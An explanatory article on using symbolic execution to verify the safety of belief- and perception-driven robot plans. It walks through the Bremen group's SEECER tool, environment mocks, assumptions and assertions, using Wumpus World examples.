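# Symbolic execution for verifying the safety of agent plans that act on beliefs and perception

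## Background: plans, beliefs, perception and symbolic execution

Symbolic execution analyses a computer program by running it on unknowns instead of particular inputs. For each path through the program, a tool works out which inputs follow that path and whether any of them leads to an error. Programmers have used the method on ordinary software since the 1970s, but its application to autonomous agents, mainly household robots, is newer. For an agent, the program is its plan, which requests sensor readings, keeps a record of the results and chooses the next action based on the readings and the record. The unknowns are facts about the agent's surroundings, such as the location of a hole in the floor, and an error is an event in those surroundings, such as the robot falling in.

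A group at the University of Bremen produced the best-documented work on this between 2019 and 2023. Meywerk's doctoral dissertation, *Modelling, Verification and Test of High-Level Robotic Plans* (2023), gives the fullest account.

### High-level plans and motion control

A person who asks a robot to put a cup on the table leaves nearly all the details unspecified. Even picking up a single object requires deciding where to stand, which hand to use, where to grip and how hard, and how to lift, as Beetz, Mösenlechner and Tenorth explain in *CRAM*. Engineers usually divide these decisions between two levels. Lower-level modules compute arm movements, recognise objects in camera images and look up stored knowledge. The high-level plan is a program that calls these modules in the right order, checks their results and responds to failures. People write most such plans by hand, as Meywerk notes,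 so they contain the usual programming mistakes.

The Bremen group worked on plans written in the CRAM Plan Language (CPL), which is part of the Cognitive Robot Abstract Machine (CRAM), a software framework for household robots that dates from 2010. CPL extends Common Lisp, and a CPL plan may use any loop, function or data structure that Lisp offers. This is convenient for programmers but makes it harder to prove properties of a plan, so several other verification projects restrict the language first.

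*The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon, 2023) shows how much a high-level plan differs from the motion plan for the same task. The high-level plan for moving an object has two steps, picking it up and placing it, and each requires the robot to stand somewhere suitable first. The motion plan has four phases: reaching, lifting, transporting and releasing. Each phase ends at a physical event, such as a finger touching the object, and has its own numerical parameters, none of which appear in the high-level plan.

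Designators connect the levels. A designator is a deliberately incomplete description of an action, object or location, written as key-value pairs. In Meywerk's example, one designator describes a cup without specifying which cup, another describes a spot on a table without coordinates, and a third describes the action of placing the cup on the spot. The robot acts only when the plan calls the function `perform` on the action designator. CRAM then chooses a particular cup, a position and an arm trajectory, using hand-written rules, machine learning and quick simulations.

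The delay is useful because the robot may learn something in the meantime. If it sees that the glass it is about to lift is full, it can add the constraint "keep upright" before the motion planner computes a trajectory.

In Lisp every function call returns a value, and `perform` is no exception. For most actions the value is `nil`, Lisp's word for "nothing" and also for "false", and the plan ignores it. A perceiving action returns what the sensors found, and this returned value is the percept. Here is a fragment of a plan for an agent that explores a dungeon:

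```
(if (perform (an action (type perceive) (signal stench)))
    (perform (an action (type shooting)))
    (perform (an action (type walking))))
```

In the first line, the agent performs a perceiving action. If the percept is true, the agent shoots an arrow; if it is false, the agent walks one room forward.

A plan also needs a stored record of the world, because most of the world is out of sight at any moment. CRAM keeps this record in a belief state, which it updates as the robot acts and as new percepts arrive. A plan can query the belief state at any time, and the pick-up plan in Beetz, Mösenlechner and Tenorth's paper begins with such a query. If the robot believes that the object is already in its hand, the plan signals success and skips the remaining steps. This saves work when the belief is true, but if the object has slipped out unnoticed, the plan signals success even though the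 gripper is empty.

Later versions of CRAM store the belief state as a simulated copy of the surroundings. Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon render an image from this copy and compare it with the real camera image to detect disagreements. The current CRAM documentation lists a Python package, PyCRAM, as the component that runs plans, but the Bremen verification work concerns the Lisp version.

### The Wumpus World

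A kitchen is a poor first example, because nobody can write down all its rules. Meywerk starts with the Wumpus World, a standard textbook exercise in artificial intelligence that goes back to a computer game of the early 1970s. The rules are these:

- The world is a rectangular grid of rooms. Room (0,0) is the southwest corner, the first coordinate grows towards the east and the second towards the north.
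- The agent enters in room (0,0) and can leave only from there. It wants to find a nugget of gold, pick it up and get out alive.
- One room holds the Wumpus, a monster that eats anyone who walks in. Some rooms hold bottomless pits. Neither the Wumpus nor the pits ever move.
- The agent can perceive only what reaches its own room: a stench if the Wumpus is next door, a breeze if a pit is next door, a glitter if the gold is in the room, and a bump if it has just walked into a wall.
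- It can turn by 90 degrees, walk one room forward, grab, shoot, climb out and perceive.
- It has one arrow. The arrow flies straight until it hits a wall or the Wumpus. A hit kills the Wumpus, and the stench disappears at once.

Take a grid of three by three rooms with the Wumpus in (1,1), a pit in (2,2) and the gold in (2,0). The agent starts in (0,0), turns to face east, walks into (1,0) and perceives a stench. The world and the agent's record of it now look like this:

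| | Environment | Agent's belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Wumpus | (1,1) | (1,1) or (2,0) |
| Pit | (2,2) | unknown |
| Gold | (2,0) | unknown |
| Size of the grid | 3 × 3 | unknown |

The agent has come from (0,0) and is still alive, so the Wumpus must be in one of the two neighbouring rooms the agent has not visited, but it cannot tell which. The other room holds the gold, and a cautious plan will turn back from both. Suppose instead that the agent shoots. It faces east, so the arrow flies through (2,0) and hits the wall. The stench remains, and from this the agent could work out that the Wumpus is to the north. The missed shot helps the agent only if the programmer wrote a plan that uses this information.

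The beliefs in the table are incomplete, but none are false. A plan can easily produce false beliefs, however. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, and the bump signal lasts only until its next action other than perceiving. If the plan adds one to the agent's stored position after every step without checking for a bump, the stored position will be one room off after the agent hits a wall, and everything it later concludes about the Wumpus will be off by the same amount.

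### What test runs miss

Developers test robot plans mainly in simulation, with a few runs on the real machine. They usually choose the simulated cases by hand, which according to Meywerk leads to poor coverage and overlooked edge cases. The three-line fragment above shows how this happens.

When the fragment runs from the start of the example world, the agent is in (0,0) facing north. There is no stench there, so the agent walks to (0,1) and survives. If the pit is in (0,1) instead of (2,2), there is still no stench in (0,0), so the program takes the same branch and the agent falls to its death. The fault is that the fragment never checks for a breeze, and the first run executed the faulty line without revealing it.

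A random test would rarely catch this bug in a large grid. If the Wumpus, one pit and the gold occupy three different rooms, none of them the entrance, a three by three grid allows 336 arrangements, and the fragment kills the agent in 36 of them. A ten by ten grid allows 941,094 arrangements, and the agent dies in 9,409, about one in a hundred. A tester who picks arrangements of the larger grid at random would need around 70 runs for an even chance of seeing a failure, even though this is a simple bug that appears on the first step. Choosing tests by hand may do worse than chance, because a programmer who forgot about breezes while writing the plan may well forget them again while choosing the tests.

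### Symbolic execution

King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, presented symbolic execution as a practical middle way between testing a program on samples and proving it correct. The program runs on symbols instead of specific numbers. Each symbol stands for every value an input could take, and the program's variables come to hold formulas over those symbols. King's simplest example is a procedure that adds three integers. Given the symbols *a*, *b* and *c*, it returns the formula *a* + *b* + *c*, so this one run covers every possible triple of integers.

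Branches are where it gets interesting. Alongside the variables and the current position in the program, the engine keeps a path condition, the list of everything that must be true of the inputs for execution to have got this far. It begins as "true", meaning no constraint at all. Suppose the engine reaches an `if` with condition *q* while the path condition is *pc*. If *pc* already implies *q*, or already implies not-*q*, only one side is possible and the engine takes it. Otherwise some inputs would go one way and some the other, so the engine splits the run in two:

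- one copy continues into the "then" part with path condition *pc* ∧ *q*;
- the other continues into the "else" part with path condition *pc* ∧ ¬*q*.

The copies have the same history up to the split and run independently after it. Repeated splits produce what King calls an execution tree. His binary search of a five-element array gives a tree with eleven finished paths, which together cover all possible contents of the array and every number that could be searched for.

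Each finished path in the tree is feasible, meaning that at least one real input satisfies its path condition, and no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths. King also points out that running the program on symbols and then substituting numbers gives the same result as substituting the numbers first. Whatever the engine establishes about the formulas is therefore true of ordinary runs.

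If the tree is finite and the engine explores all of it, the result is a proof. But many programs have infinite trees. For example, King's procedure for raising *x* to the power *y* runs its loop *y* times, so each value of *y* from 1 upwards adds another path and the engine never finishes. For such programs, symbolic execution remains a form of testing unless someone bounds the loop or supplies an inductive argument.

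To check anything, the engine needs to know what counts as right. The programmer states this with two extra instructions. `assume(c)` adds the condition *c* to the path condition and so removes from consideration every input that violates it, for instance a dungeon with two pits in one room. `assert(c)` claims that *c* is true at this point on every path that reaches it. When the engine meets an assertion, it looks for an exception to the claim by asking whether any input can satisfy

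*pc* ∧ ¬*c*

If none can, the assertion is safe on this path. If one can, that input is a counterexample, and the programmer can run the program on it and watch it fail.

A separate program, the SMT solver, answers the question. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". Plain satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. SMT also allows arithmetic in the formula, such as 2*x* + *y* ≤ 7. If the arithmetic is linear (no variable multiplies another), a solver can always reach an answer in principle, though the worst cases take very long. No method can settle every case with unrestricted integer arithmetic, so a solver may stop without an answer. King had to use his own formula prover from an earlier project. Course slides from the University of Washington date the practical use of symbolic execution from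 2005 onwards and list SMT solvers first among the reasons.

Meywerk illustrates the whole procedure with a function that computes the absolute value of an integer. In simplified notation:

```
if num < 0:
    result = -num
else:
    result = num
assert result >= 0
```

The engine starts with `num` as a symbol and the path condition "true". At the `if`, both sides are possible, so it splits.

On the path where `num` is negative, the path condition is num < 0 and `result` holds the formula −num. The query at the assertion is num < 0 ∧ ¬(−num ≥ 0). No negative number has a negative negation, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

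On the other path, the condition is num ≥ 0 and `result` holds num. The query is num ≥ 0 ∧ ¬(num ≥ 0), which is a contradiction. Neither path can violate the assertion and there are no others, so the assertion is proved for every integer. If the programmer had forgotten the minus sign, the first query would have been num < 0 ∧ ¬(num ≥ 0), and the solver would have returned a counterexample such as num = −1.

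The proof is about mathematical integers, though, which computers rarely use. A machine that stores integers in 32 bits can represent −2,147,483,648 but not its positive counterpart. Negating it commonly gives the same negative number back, so the assertion fails. King explicitly set overflow aside when he defined his ideal version of the method. A solver can catch the error if the engine describes the numbers as strings of 32 bits, which SMT also allows. The error came from how the numbers were described, not from the logic, and a robot's surroundings are much harder to describe than an integer.

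### Why plans need more than ordinary program analysis

In ordinary symbolic execution, as *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2018) describes it, any value that the code alone does not determine, such as data read from a stream, becomes a symbol. Treating percepts the same way, by giving each perceiving action a fresh, unconstrained symbol, would work badly.

Percepts depend on each other. An agent that perceives twice in the same room, doing nothing in between, must get the same answer both times. If the engine represented the two percepts with independent symbols, it would also follow a path on which the stench is present the first time and absent the second, and it would report accidents that could not happen. Percepts also depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, whether a stench remains after a shot depends on where the Wumpus was, where the agent stood and which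 way it faced. The plan's code contains very little of this connection between actions and later percepts.

The safety condition, "the agent never enters a room with a pit", is also a problem. It refers to the pit's position, which no variable in the three-line fragment holds, so an assertion about the plan's own variables cannot express it.

The engine also cannot follow `perform` into the real code, because that call invokes the motion planner, the vision system and everything else that CRAM uses to turn a designator into movement, which is far too much to execute symbolically.

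Dinh and Holvoet observe in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions* that most approaches to verifying agents check the agent's internal reasoning without considering the environment it operates in. Such a check can show that an agent always picks an action it believes to be safe, but an agent with wrong beliefs can pass the check and still walk into a pit. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) state in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* that anyone who applies formal verification to a system that interacts with the real world has to use a model of the environment.

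The first Bremen paper, *Towards Formal Verification of Plans for Cognition-enabled Autonomous Robotic Agents* (2019) by Meywerk, Walter and colleagues, accordingly put the plan, the environment and the belief state into one formal model. In their later work on CPL, a stand-in for `perform` acts on the modelled world instead of the real one. The positions of the Wumpus and the pit can then be symbols, and the fault in the dungeon fragment becomes an ordinary solver query. Write *W* for the Wumpus's room and *P* for the pit's. The agent walks north out of (0,0) only if it perceives no stench there, so the path condition is that *W* is neither (0,1) nor (1,0). The assertion after the step is that the agent's new room, (0,1), contains neither danger. The query is

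*W* ≠ (0,1) ∧ *W* ≠ (1,0) ∧ (*P* = (0,1) ∨ *W* = (0,1))

and *P* = (0,1) with *W* = (1,1) satisfies it. That is the arrangement with the pit moved next to the entrance, and the solver finds it without anyone having thought to test for a breeze.

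## Building one model from plan, belief state and environment

The solver found the fatal pit because one query combined a branch in the plan with the position of a pit, which the plan never mentions. To produce such queries, a verifier needs the plan, the agent's record of the world and the world itself in a single program that it can run from start to finish. Meywerk builds this program from four parts:

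- the plan, as its programmer wrote it;
- an environment model, with variables for the positions of the agent, the Wumpus, the pits and the gold, and code that changes them when the agent acts;
- the belief state, which holds what the plan has recorded about the dungeon so far;
- annotations, which create the symbolic variables and state the assumptions and assertions.

The plan reaches the environment model and the belief state through mocks. A mock is a function that the plan calls in the same way as the real one, but that does something much simpler. The most important mock replaces `perform`. The Bremen group's tool, SEECER (Symbolic Execution Engine for Cognition-Enabled Robotics), executes the combined program.

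### From Lisp to bytecode

Lisp programs consist of nested expressions. In the dungeon fragment, a designator is inside a call to `perform`, which is inside an `if`. A symbolic execution engine must be able to stop at any branch, copy its whole state and later resume from the copy, which is easier when the program is a flat list of numbered instructions. Meywerk gets such a list by compiling the program with CLisp. Most Lisp compilers produce machine language, but CLisp produces bytecode, a list of simple instructions for an imaginary machine.

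This machine has a stack of values, a stack of the function calls in progress, a table of global variables and a register for the result of the last instruction. Meywerk's example is a function that tests whether a number is even. Slightly simplified, and with the number already on the stack, its bytecode looks like this:

```
      load 2
      push
      call MOD            ; remainder after division by 2
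      push
      call ZEROP          ; is the remainder zero?
      store IS-EVEN
      jump-if-true A
      load "ODD"
      push
      jump B
A:    load "EVEN"
      push
B:    return
```

For the number 7, `MOD` takes 7 and 2 off the stack and produces the remainder 1. `ZEROP` compares the remainder with zero and produces `nil`, so the machine does not jump and the function returns "ODD". If the number is a symbol *n*, the same instructions put the formula *n* mod 2 = 0 into the register, and the engine does not have to choose a branch until it reaches the conditional jump.

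The environment model and the belief state are Lisp code too, so the compiler compiles all three to the same bytecode. A formula from the environment, such as the condition for a stench, can pass through the plan's variables and reach one of the plan's jumps. An assertion can refer to both a plan variable and the coordinates of a pit.

For the joint model in their 2019 paper, Meywerk and colleagues designed a new language, the Intermediate Plan Verification Language (IPVL), and built a symbolic execution engine for it. A purpose-built language can leave out the features that make Lisp hard to analyse. But the plan has to be translated into that language first, and a mistake in the translation can hide a bug or create one. If the engine executes bytecode instead, an existing compiler does the translation.

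Symbolic execution can run the plan's own code, while model checking usually works on a separate model of the program. Meywerk counts this as an advantage of symbolic execution, but somebody still has to model the environment. The proof also applies to the bytecode that CLisp produces, so if the robot runs the plan under another Lisp compiler, the proof carries over only if both compilers treat the source code alike.

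### A stand-in for `perform`

The real `perform` runs a large amount of software. Lecture slides from the University of Bremen (2021) list five core elements of CRAM: the executive that runs the plan, knowledge bases with their reasoning procedures, a perception system called RoboSherlock, a motion system called Giskard, and a component for reasoning about the robot's own performance.

The mock skips all of this. It reads the type of the action from the designator and changes a few variables. Here is Meywerk's pseudo-code in condensed form:

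```
perform(action):
    if action.type is not perceiving:
        bump = false

    case turning:
        if action.direction is right: turn 90° clockwise
        else: turn 90° counterclockwise
    case walking:
        if the agent faces a wall: bump = true
        else: move the agent one room forward
    case grabbing:
        if the agent is in the gold's room:
            remove the gold; has_gold = true
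    case shooting:
        if has_arrow:
            has_arrow = false
            if the Wumpus is straight ahead: remove the Wumpus
    case climbing:
        if the agent is in (0,0): leave the dungeon
    case perceiving:
        return true if action.signal is present in this room,
        otherwise false
```

The first two lines deal with the bump signal. If an agent in (2,0) of the three-by-three grid faces east and walks, it hits a wall, so the mock leaves its position unchanged and sets `bump` to true. The plan can then query breeze, stench and bump in any order. If the agent turns before the plan queries `bump`, the signal resets to false and the plan can no longer detect that the walk failed.

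The combined program can need two records of the same fact, such as whether the agent still has its arrow. The environment model stores this in the variable `has_arrow`, and a second shot does nothing. The mock does not report this to the plan, so a plan that depends on the arrow has to keep its own variable and update it after shooting, as one of Meywerk's test plans does. The programmer has to make sure that the two variables always agree.

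The mock has no case for the agent dying. If the agent walks into a pit, its coordinates match the pit's and execution continues normally. This becomes an error only if an assertion checks for it.

Meywerk leaves the code for perceiving out of the pseudo-code because of its length, but the rules of the dungeon determine what it must compute. For an agent in room (*a*, *b*) and a living Wumpus in room (*x*, *y*), there is a stench exactly when

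|*x* − *a*| + |*y* − *b*| = 1

since this is what it means for two rooms to be next door to each other. If *x* and *y* are symbols, the percept is this formula, and the engine does not need to know yet whether it is true.

The Wumpus World example can now run on symbols. The agent stands in (1,0) facing east with its arrow unused, and the Wumpus is in an unknown room (*x*, *y*). The percept for a stench is |*x* − 1| + |*y*| = 1. On a three by three grid, the rooms (0,0), (2,0) and (1,1) satisfy it, and an assumption rules out the entrance, (0,0). On the path where the plan finds a stench, the path condition therefore leaves (2,0) and (1,1). Then the agent shoots, and the mock removes the Wumpus if *y* = 0 and *x* > 1. If the plan checks for a stench again, the result is true only if the Wumpus is in (1,1). The engine therefore derives the Wumpus's location from the missed shot, whether or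 not the plan includes that inference.

If the agent checks for a stench twice with no action in between, both checks return the same formula, so the results cannot contradict each other, as they could if each check returned an independent symbol.

Verifiers in other fields have the same difficulty with functions they have no model for. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for rules, written in a small language called CEL, that limit what AI agents may do. According to the paper, such functions cause traditional tools to report false bugs, so Google's verifier tracks whether a suspected bug depends on one. Meywerk avoids the problem by giving every action in the dungeon a definite meaning.

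The drawback is that perception in the model is perfect. The mock returns true exactly when the signal is present, so the agent never misses a breeze and never smells a Wumpus that is not there. If a real sensor misses one breeze in a hundred, a proof that uses this mock does not cover the runs in which the sensor misses one. Actions are also perfect, so an agent that grabs in the gold's room always gets the gold.

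None of this is built into the method, so the modeller has to add it. Meywerk points out that the environment model can include additional symbolic variables and assumptions, for instance a Boolean that determines whether a sensor reading is wrong. *Symbolic Fault Injection for Plan-based Robotics* (Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler, 2022) uses this approach to let every basic action fail. The mock for the Wumpus World includes no such errors.

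### What is symbolic and what is fixed

SEECER adds three functions to Lisp, `sym-int`, `sym-real` and `sym-bool`, each of which creates a new symbolic variable of the corresponding type. The person who sets up the verification decides which facts get a symbol and which get an ordinary value. In the Wumpus World experiments, Meywerk divides them like this:

| Symbolic | Concrete |
|---|---|
| Position of the Wumpus | Start room of the agent, always (0,0) |
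| Position of the gold | Size of the grid, from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 |
| Position of each pit | Number of pits: 0, 1 or 5 |
| | One Wumpus and one nugget of gold |

Each plan has 24 separate verification problems, one for each combination of eight grid sizes and three numbers of pits. A proof for the 5×5 grid with one pit holds for every position of the pit, but not for two pits or a 6×6 grid.

Making the grid size a symbol too would let the engine prove everything at once, but it would take a lot of computation. With a known grid and start room, the engine can work out where the agent is after any given series of moves, and therefore whether it faces a wall. If the size were unknown, there might or might not be a wall in front of the agent after almost every step, and the engine would have to follow both possibilities.

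SEECER allows symbols only for integers, real numbers and Booleans. Lists and objects can contain symbols but cannot themselves be symbols, so a model can include a list of five pits in unknown rooms but not a list of unknown length.

A fresh symbol has no restrictions. The three by three dungeon with one pit needs six symbolic integers, two each for the Wumpus, the pit and the gold, and without assumptions the engine would consider cases such as a Wumpus in room (−4, 900). Assumptions exclude these cases. If every coordinate has to be 0, 1 or 2, 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 arrangements remain. If the three also have to be in different rooms, 504 remain, and if none of them may be in the entrance, 336 remain, the same number that the random tester faced. Meywerk requires the initial configuration to be valid in this sense, for example that no two pits share a room.

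Leaving out an assumption usually causes false alarms. For example, in 112 of the 504 arrangements, the agent starts in the same room as the pit or the Wumpus, so no plan can be safe. The programmer sees that the counterexample is unrealistic and adds the missing assumption.

An assumption that is too strong is worse, because nothing draws attention to it. Suppose we assume there is no pit next to the entrance and check the fragment that never checks for a breeze. The agent walks north only if there is no stench, so the Wumpus is not in (0,1), and the assumption rules out a pit there. The engine finds no violation, and the buggy fragment passes. The fragment is safe in every dungeon that satisfies the assumption, but anyone who reads "safe" without reading the assumptions will be misled.

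In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. If a modeller asks for ten pits in ten different rooms of a three by three grid, no arrangement satisfies the request. The engine drops a path as soon as its assumptions become unsatisfiable, so it never reaches an assertion that could fail, and every plan passes. An easy way to catch this is to put an assertion that is always false directly after the assumptions. If the engine doesn't report a violation there, the assumptions have left no configurations to check.

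### Three classes of assertion

Meywerk writes assertions for three purposes. The most important are the safety assertions, which state that the agent never walks into a pit or the Wumpus. In the model, this means the agent's coordinates must differ from those of every pit and, while the Wumpus is alive, from its coordinates too. These conditions depend only on the environment, regardless of what the agent believed when it took the step.

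Consistency assertions compare the belief state with the environment model, for example the agent's stored position with its actual one. Meywerk finds them particularly useful during development, because a wrong belief may take a long time to cause harm. An agent that walks into a wall and records a step it never took is in no immediate danger. It may fall into a pit twenty actions later, or it may get out safely. A consistency assertion can fail right after the wrong entry, next to the line that caused it, while a safety assertion fails only when the agent falls. It is less obvious what counts as agreement when a belief is true but incomplete, such as "the Wumpus is in (1,1) or (2,0)".

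The remaining class guards against livelock, in which the agent keeps acting without getting anywhere, for instance by walking in circles. Meywerk sets a maximum number of actions and asserts that the agent never exceeds it. To implement this, the modeller can add a counter to the mock:

```
count = count + 1
assert(count <= 200)
```

The second line needs to be an assertion rather than an assumption. If a bug in the plan sends the agent round the same four rooms forever in some dungeons, the assertion fails on the 201st action and the engine returns one of those dungeons. With `assume` instead of `assert`, the path condition would become unsatisfiable at that action, and the engine would drop the path without reporting the bug. A clean result would then mean only that nothing went wrong in the first 200 actions.

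If the engine explores every path to its end and the assertion always holds, this proves that the plan stops after at most 200 actions in every dungeon the assumptions allow. A failed assertion is weaker evidence, since the plan may be slow rather than stuck. Visiting every room of a ten by ten grid takes at least 99 steps, not counting turns and perception, so the cap should grow with the grid.

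A plan can satisfy all three classes and still be useless. An agent that climbs out of the dungeon as its first action meets no danger, holds no false beliefs and then stops. Meywerk admits that the two test plans are not optimal at finding the gold, and no assertion requires them to find it. In some dungeons pits block every route to the gold, so an assertion that the agent always leaves with the gold would fail for every plan. To add a usable assertion about finding the gold, the modeller would first have to specify the dungeons in which success is possible.

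### One environment per plan

A programmer can replace the environment model without changing the plan, and so check the same plan in several worlds. The drawback of writing the environment in code, according to Meywerk, is that the code has to be written specifically for the plan under verification, so it is harder to reuse for other plans. The Wumpus mock covers six types of action and returns percepts in the form that the dungeon plans expect. A plan for stocking shelves needs other actions and objects, and so a new mock. The code also cannot serve other purposes, such as finding a plan. *Verifying Safety Properties of Robotic Plans operating in Real-World Environments* (2020), by Meywerk, Walter and colleagues, therefore describes the environment in logic, which one general mock can handle.

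Writing the model is hard in any notation. Dinh and Holvoet note that accurate environment models are difficult to obtain for robots, which often work in open, changing and unstructured places. Meywerk and colleagues call even logic-based modelling laborious and error-prone. The dungeon is easy to model because its rules fit on half a page and the mock only has to reproduce them.

Mistakes in the mock can also go unnoticed, especially if they make the modelled world safer than the real one. Suppose the modeller treats diagonal cells as adjacent, so that a pit in (1,1) causes a breeze in (0,0). Suppose also that a plan checks for a breeze and a stench at the entrance and climbs out if it finds either. Otherwise the agent walks north, turns east and walks into (1,1) without checking again. This plan is safe in the faulty model, because if there is no breeze or stench at the entrance, there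 is no danger in (1,1), and SEECER would report a proof. Under the real rules, a pit in (1,1) causes no breeze at the entrance, and the agent falls in. If the same person wrote the plan and the model, they may well have made the same mistake in both.

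## How the paths of a plan are enumerated

A plan that is a fixed list of actions can be checked without search. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a verifier for such plans. It applies the actions one by one to produce a single chain of states, which record facts such as where the robot is, which objects are hot or sharp, and how close people are, and it checks the safety conditions at every state. The paper calls this symbolic execution, but there is only one path to follow. A plan that branches on percepts can have thousands of paths, and SEECER has to find every path that at least one initial configuration leads to.

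### States, scheduler and interpreter

SEECER represents a partly finished run of the combined program as an execution state. Meywerk defines it as four items:

- the path condition;
- the instruction pointer, which gives the next bytecode instruction;
- the value stack, which holds intermediate results;
- the table of global variables, which includes the positions of the agent and the pits, since the environment model is part of the program.

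Meywerk and colleagues' 2022 description of the tool also lists a stack of the function calls in progress. At the start, the path condition is "true", the pointer is at the first instruction, and the stack and the table are empty.

Two components share the work. The scheduler keeps the unfinished states and picks one. The interpreter executes that state's instructions one after another until one of three things happens:

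1. The program ends. This path is complete.
2. An assumption contradicts the path condition. No initial configuration is left on this path, so SEECER drops it.
3. A conditional jump could go either way. The interpreter hands back two states instead of one.

New paths come only from the third case. Suppose the instruction is "jump to *L* if *c* is true". Often *c* is an ordinary truth value, for example because the agent's position is known, and the interpreter simply carries on. If *c* is a formula that doesn't simplify to true or false, the interpreter asks the solver which directions are feasible, as in King's method. It returns to the scheduler only if both are, with two copies of the state:

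| | Before the jump | Copy that jumps | Copy that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path condition | *pc* | *pc* ∧ *c* | *pc* ∧ ¬*c* |
| Next instruction | the jump | the one at *L* | the one after the jump |
| Value stack | *v* | *v* | *v* |
| Global variables | *g* | *g* | *g* |

To save memory, the scheduler searches depth first, following one path to its end before it goes back to the most recent alternative. If every path splits twenty times, a depth-first search never has more than twenty states waiting, while a breadth-first search, which advances all paths together, ends up with over a million. The order makes no difference to a proof, because SEECER has to finish every path. If the plan has a bug, the order determines how much SEECER explores before finding the bug.

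When the interpreter reaches an assertion, it uses the solver to look for a counterexample. It also checks automatically for some errors, such as division by zero. If a check fails, SEECER stops and returns a counterexample, from which the programmer can reconstruct the dungeon, the state of the plan and the assertion that failed. If the scheduler runs out of unfinished states first, the plan is correct with respect to the environment model, the assumptions and the assertions.

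Stopping at the first failure is inconvenient for someone who wants a list of all failures. Meywerk and colleagues therefore added a setting for failures that no part of the plan handles. Under this setting, such a failure ends only the current path, and SEECER reports all of them when the search is over.

### A dungeon with four rooms

The following example is invented for illustration and doesn't come from the Bremen papers. It is small enough to write out every query.

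The grid is two by two. There is one pit, which is not in the start room, and there is no Wumpus and no gold. The agent starts in (0,0). In the plan below, "breeze" stands for a perceiving action, and the turns are left out:

```
if breeze:
    climb out
else:
    walk north
    if breeze:
        walk back south
        climb out
    else:
        walk east
```

The pit is in room (*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* are symbolic variables. The assumptions *A* are that each variable is 0 or 1 and that they are not both 0. This leaves three initial configurations, with the pit in (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1). An assertion after every walk checks that the agent is not in the pit's room.

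The mock returns each percept as a formula. There is a breeze in (0,0) exactly when *x* + *y* = 1 (formula *B*₁), and in (0,1) exactly when *x* + |*y* − 1| = 1 (formula *B*₂).

At the first test, the path condition is *A* and the interpreter sends two queries:

- *A* ∧ *B*₁ is satisfiable, for example with the pit in (1,0).
- *A* ∧ ¬*B*₁ is satisfiable, with the pit in (1,1).

Both directions are possible, so the interpreter splits the state. Suppose the scheduler continues with the breeze copy, where the agent climbs out and the program ends. This path covers two of the three configurations, and since the agent never walks, there is no assertion to check.

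The scheduler then takes up the other copy, whose path condition is *A* ∧ ¬*B*₁. The agent walks north into (0,1). The mock first tests whether the agent faces a wall, but the grid size and the agent's position are known, so this takes no query. The assertion does:

*A* ∧ ¬*B*₁ ∧ *x* = 0 ∧ *y* = 1

This is unsatisfiable, because a pit in (0,1) would have caused a breeze at the entrance. At the second test, the interpreter again sends two queries:

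- *A* ∧ ¬*B*₁ ∧ *B*₂ is satisfiable, with the pit in (1,1).
- *A* ∧ ¬*B*₁ ∧ ¬*B*₂ is unsatisfiable.

Only one direction is possible, so the state doesn't split. The agent perceives a breeze and walks back to (0,0). The assertion there would fail only if the pit were in (0,0), which *A* excludes. The agent then climbs out, which leaves no unfinished states. This proves the plan safe with six queries, not counting any for the assumptions themselves.

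The code contains three paths, and two of them are feasible:

| Path through the code | Path condition | Position of the pit |
|---|---|---|
| Breeze at the entrance | *A* ∧ *B*₁ | (1,0) or (0,1) |
| No breeze, then a breeze | *A* ∧ ¬*B*₁ ∧ *B*₂ | (1,1) |
| No breeze twice | *A* ∧ ¬*B*₁ ∧ ¬*B*₂ | none |

The agent never walks east on this grid, because every possible pit position causes a breeze in at least one of the two rooms. On a three by three grid, the third path becomes feasible, with the pit in (2,0), (2,1), (1,2) or (2,2). Walking east is safe in all four cases.

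If each percept had an independent symbol, the third path would be feasible even on the small grid, and the first step north would look fatal.

On the first path, SEECER does not determine whether the pit is to the north or to the east. The plan does the same thing in both cases, so one path covers them. The agent can't tell the two cases apart either, which makes path conditions useful for checking beliefs as well as safety.

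There also can't be more feasible paths than initial configurations, because nothing in this dungeon happens by chance, so each configuration leads to exactly one run of the plan. Symbolic execution saves work to the extent that configurations share paths. In this example it saves one run out of three.

### The same plan with the first test inverted

Suppose the programmer mistakenly reverses the first test, so that the agent climbs out if there is no breeze and walks north if there is one.

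The first two queries are the same as before, and the state splits in the same way. But now the copy with path condition *A* ∧ *B*₁ is the one that walks north, and the query at the assertion is

*A* ∧ *B*₁ ∧ *x* = 0 ∧ *y* = 1

This is satisfiable, and the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. SEECER stops and returns a dungeon with the pit directly north of the entrance.

The agent survives in both of the other dungeons. If the pit is in (1,1), there is no breeze at the entrance and the agent leaves. If the pit is in (1,0), the agent perceives a breeze, walks north anyway, perceives nothing in (0,1) and walks east into (1,1). So a test run with the pit in (1,0) takes the faulty branch and passes. SEECER finds the bug on that branch because the query at the assertion covers every pit position that leads there.

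### Branches in the environment code

The original plan has two feasible paths only if the mock computes "breeze" as a single formula. A modeller could just as well write it like this:

```
if the pit is in the room to the east:   return true
if the pit is in the room to the north:  return true
if the pit is in the room to the west:   return true
if the pit is in the room to the south:  return true
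return false
```

This code returns the same answers, but each line compiles to a conditional jump, and SEECER treats a jump in the environment model just like one in the plan. At the entrance, the state splits on whether the pit is to the east, and the copy where it isn't splits again on whether the pit is to the north. This produces three paths, one for each configuration. Two of them return the same percept and then go through the same lines of the plan. The proof still works, but it takes as many runs as testing every dungeon.

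In the middle of a larger grid, a single perceiving action written this way can split a state into five instead of two. This mistake is easy to make because some code that looks like a single formula contains branches. Lisp's `or`, for instance, stops at its first true argument, so compilers usually turn it into conditional jumps as well.

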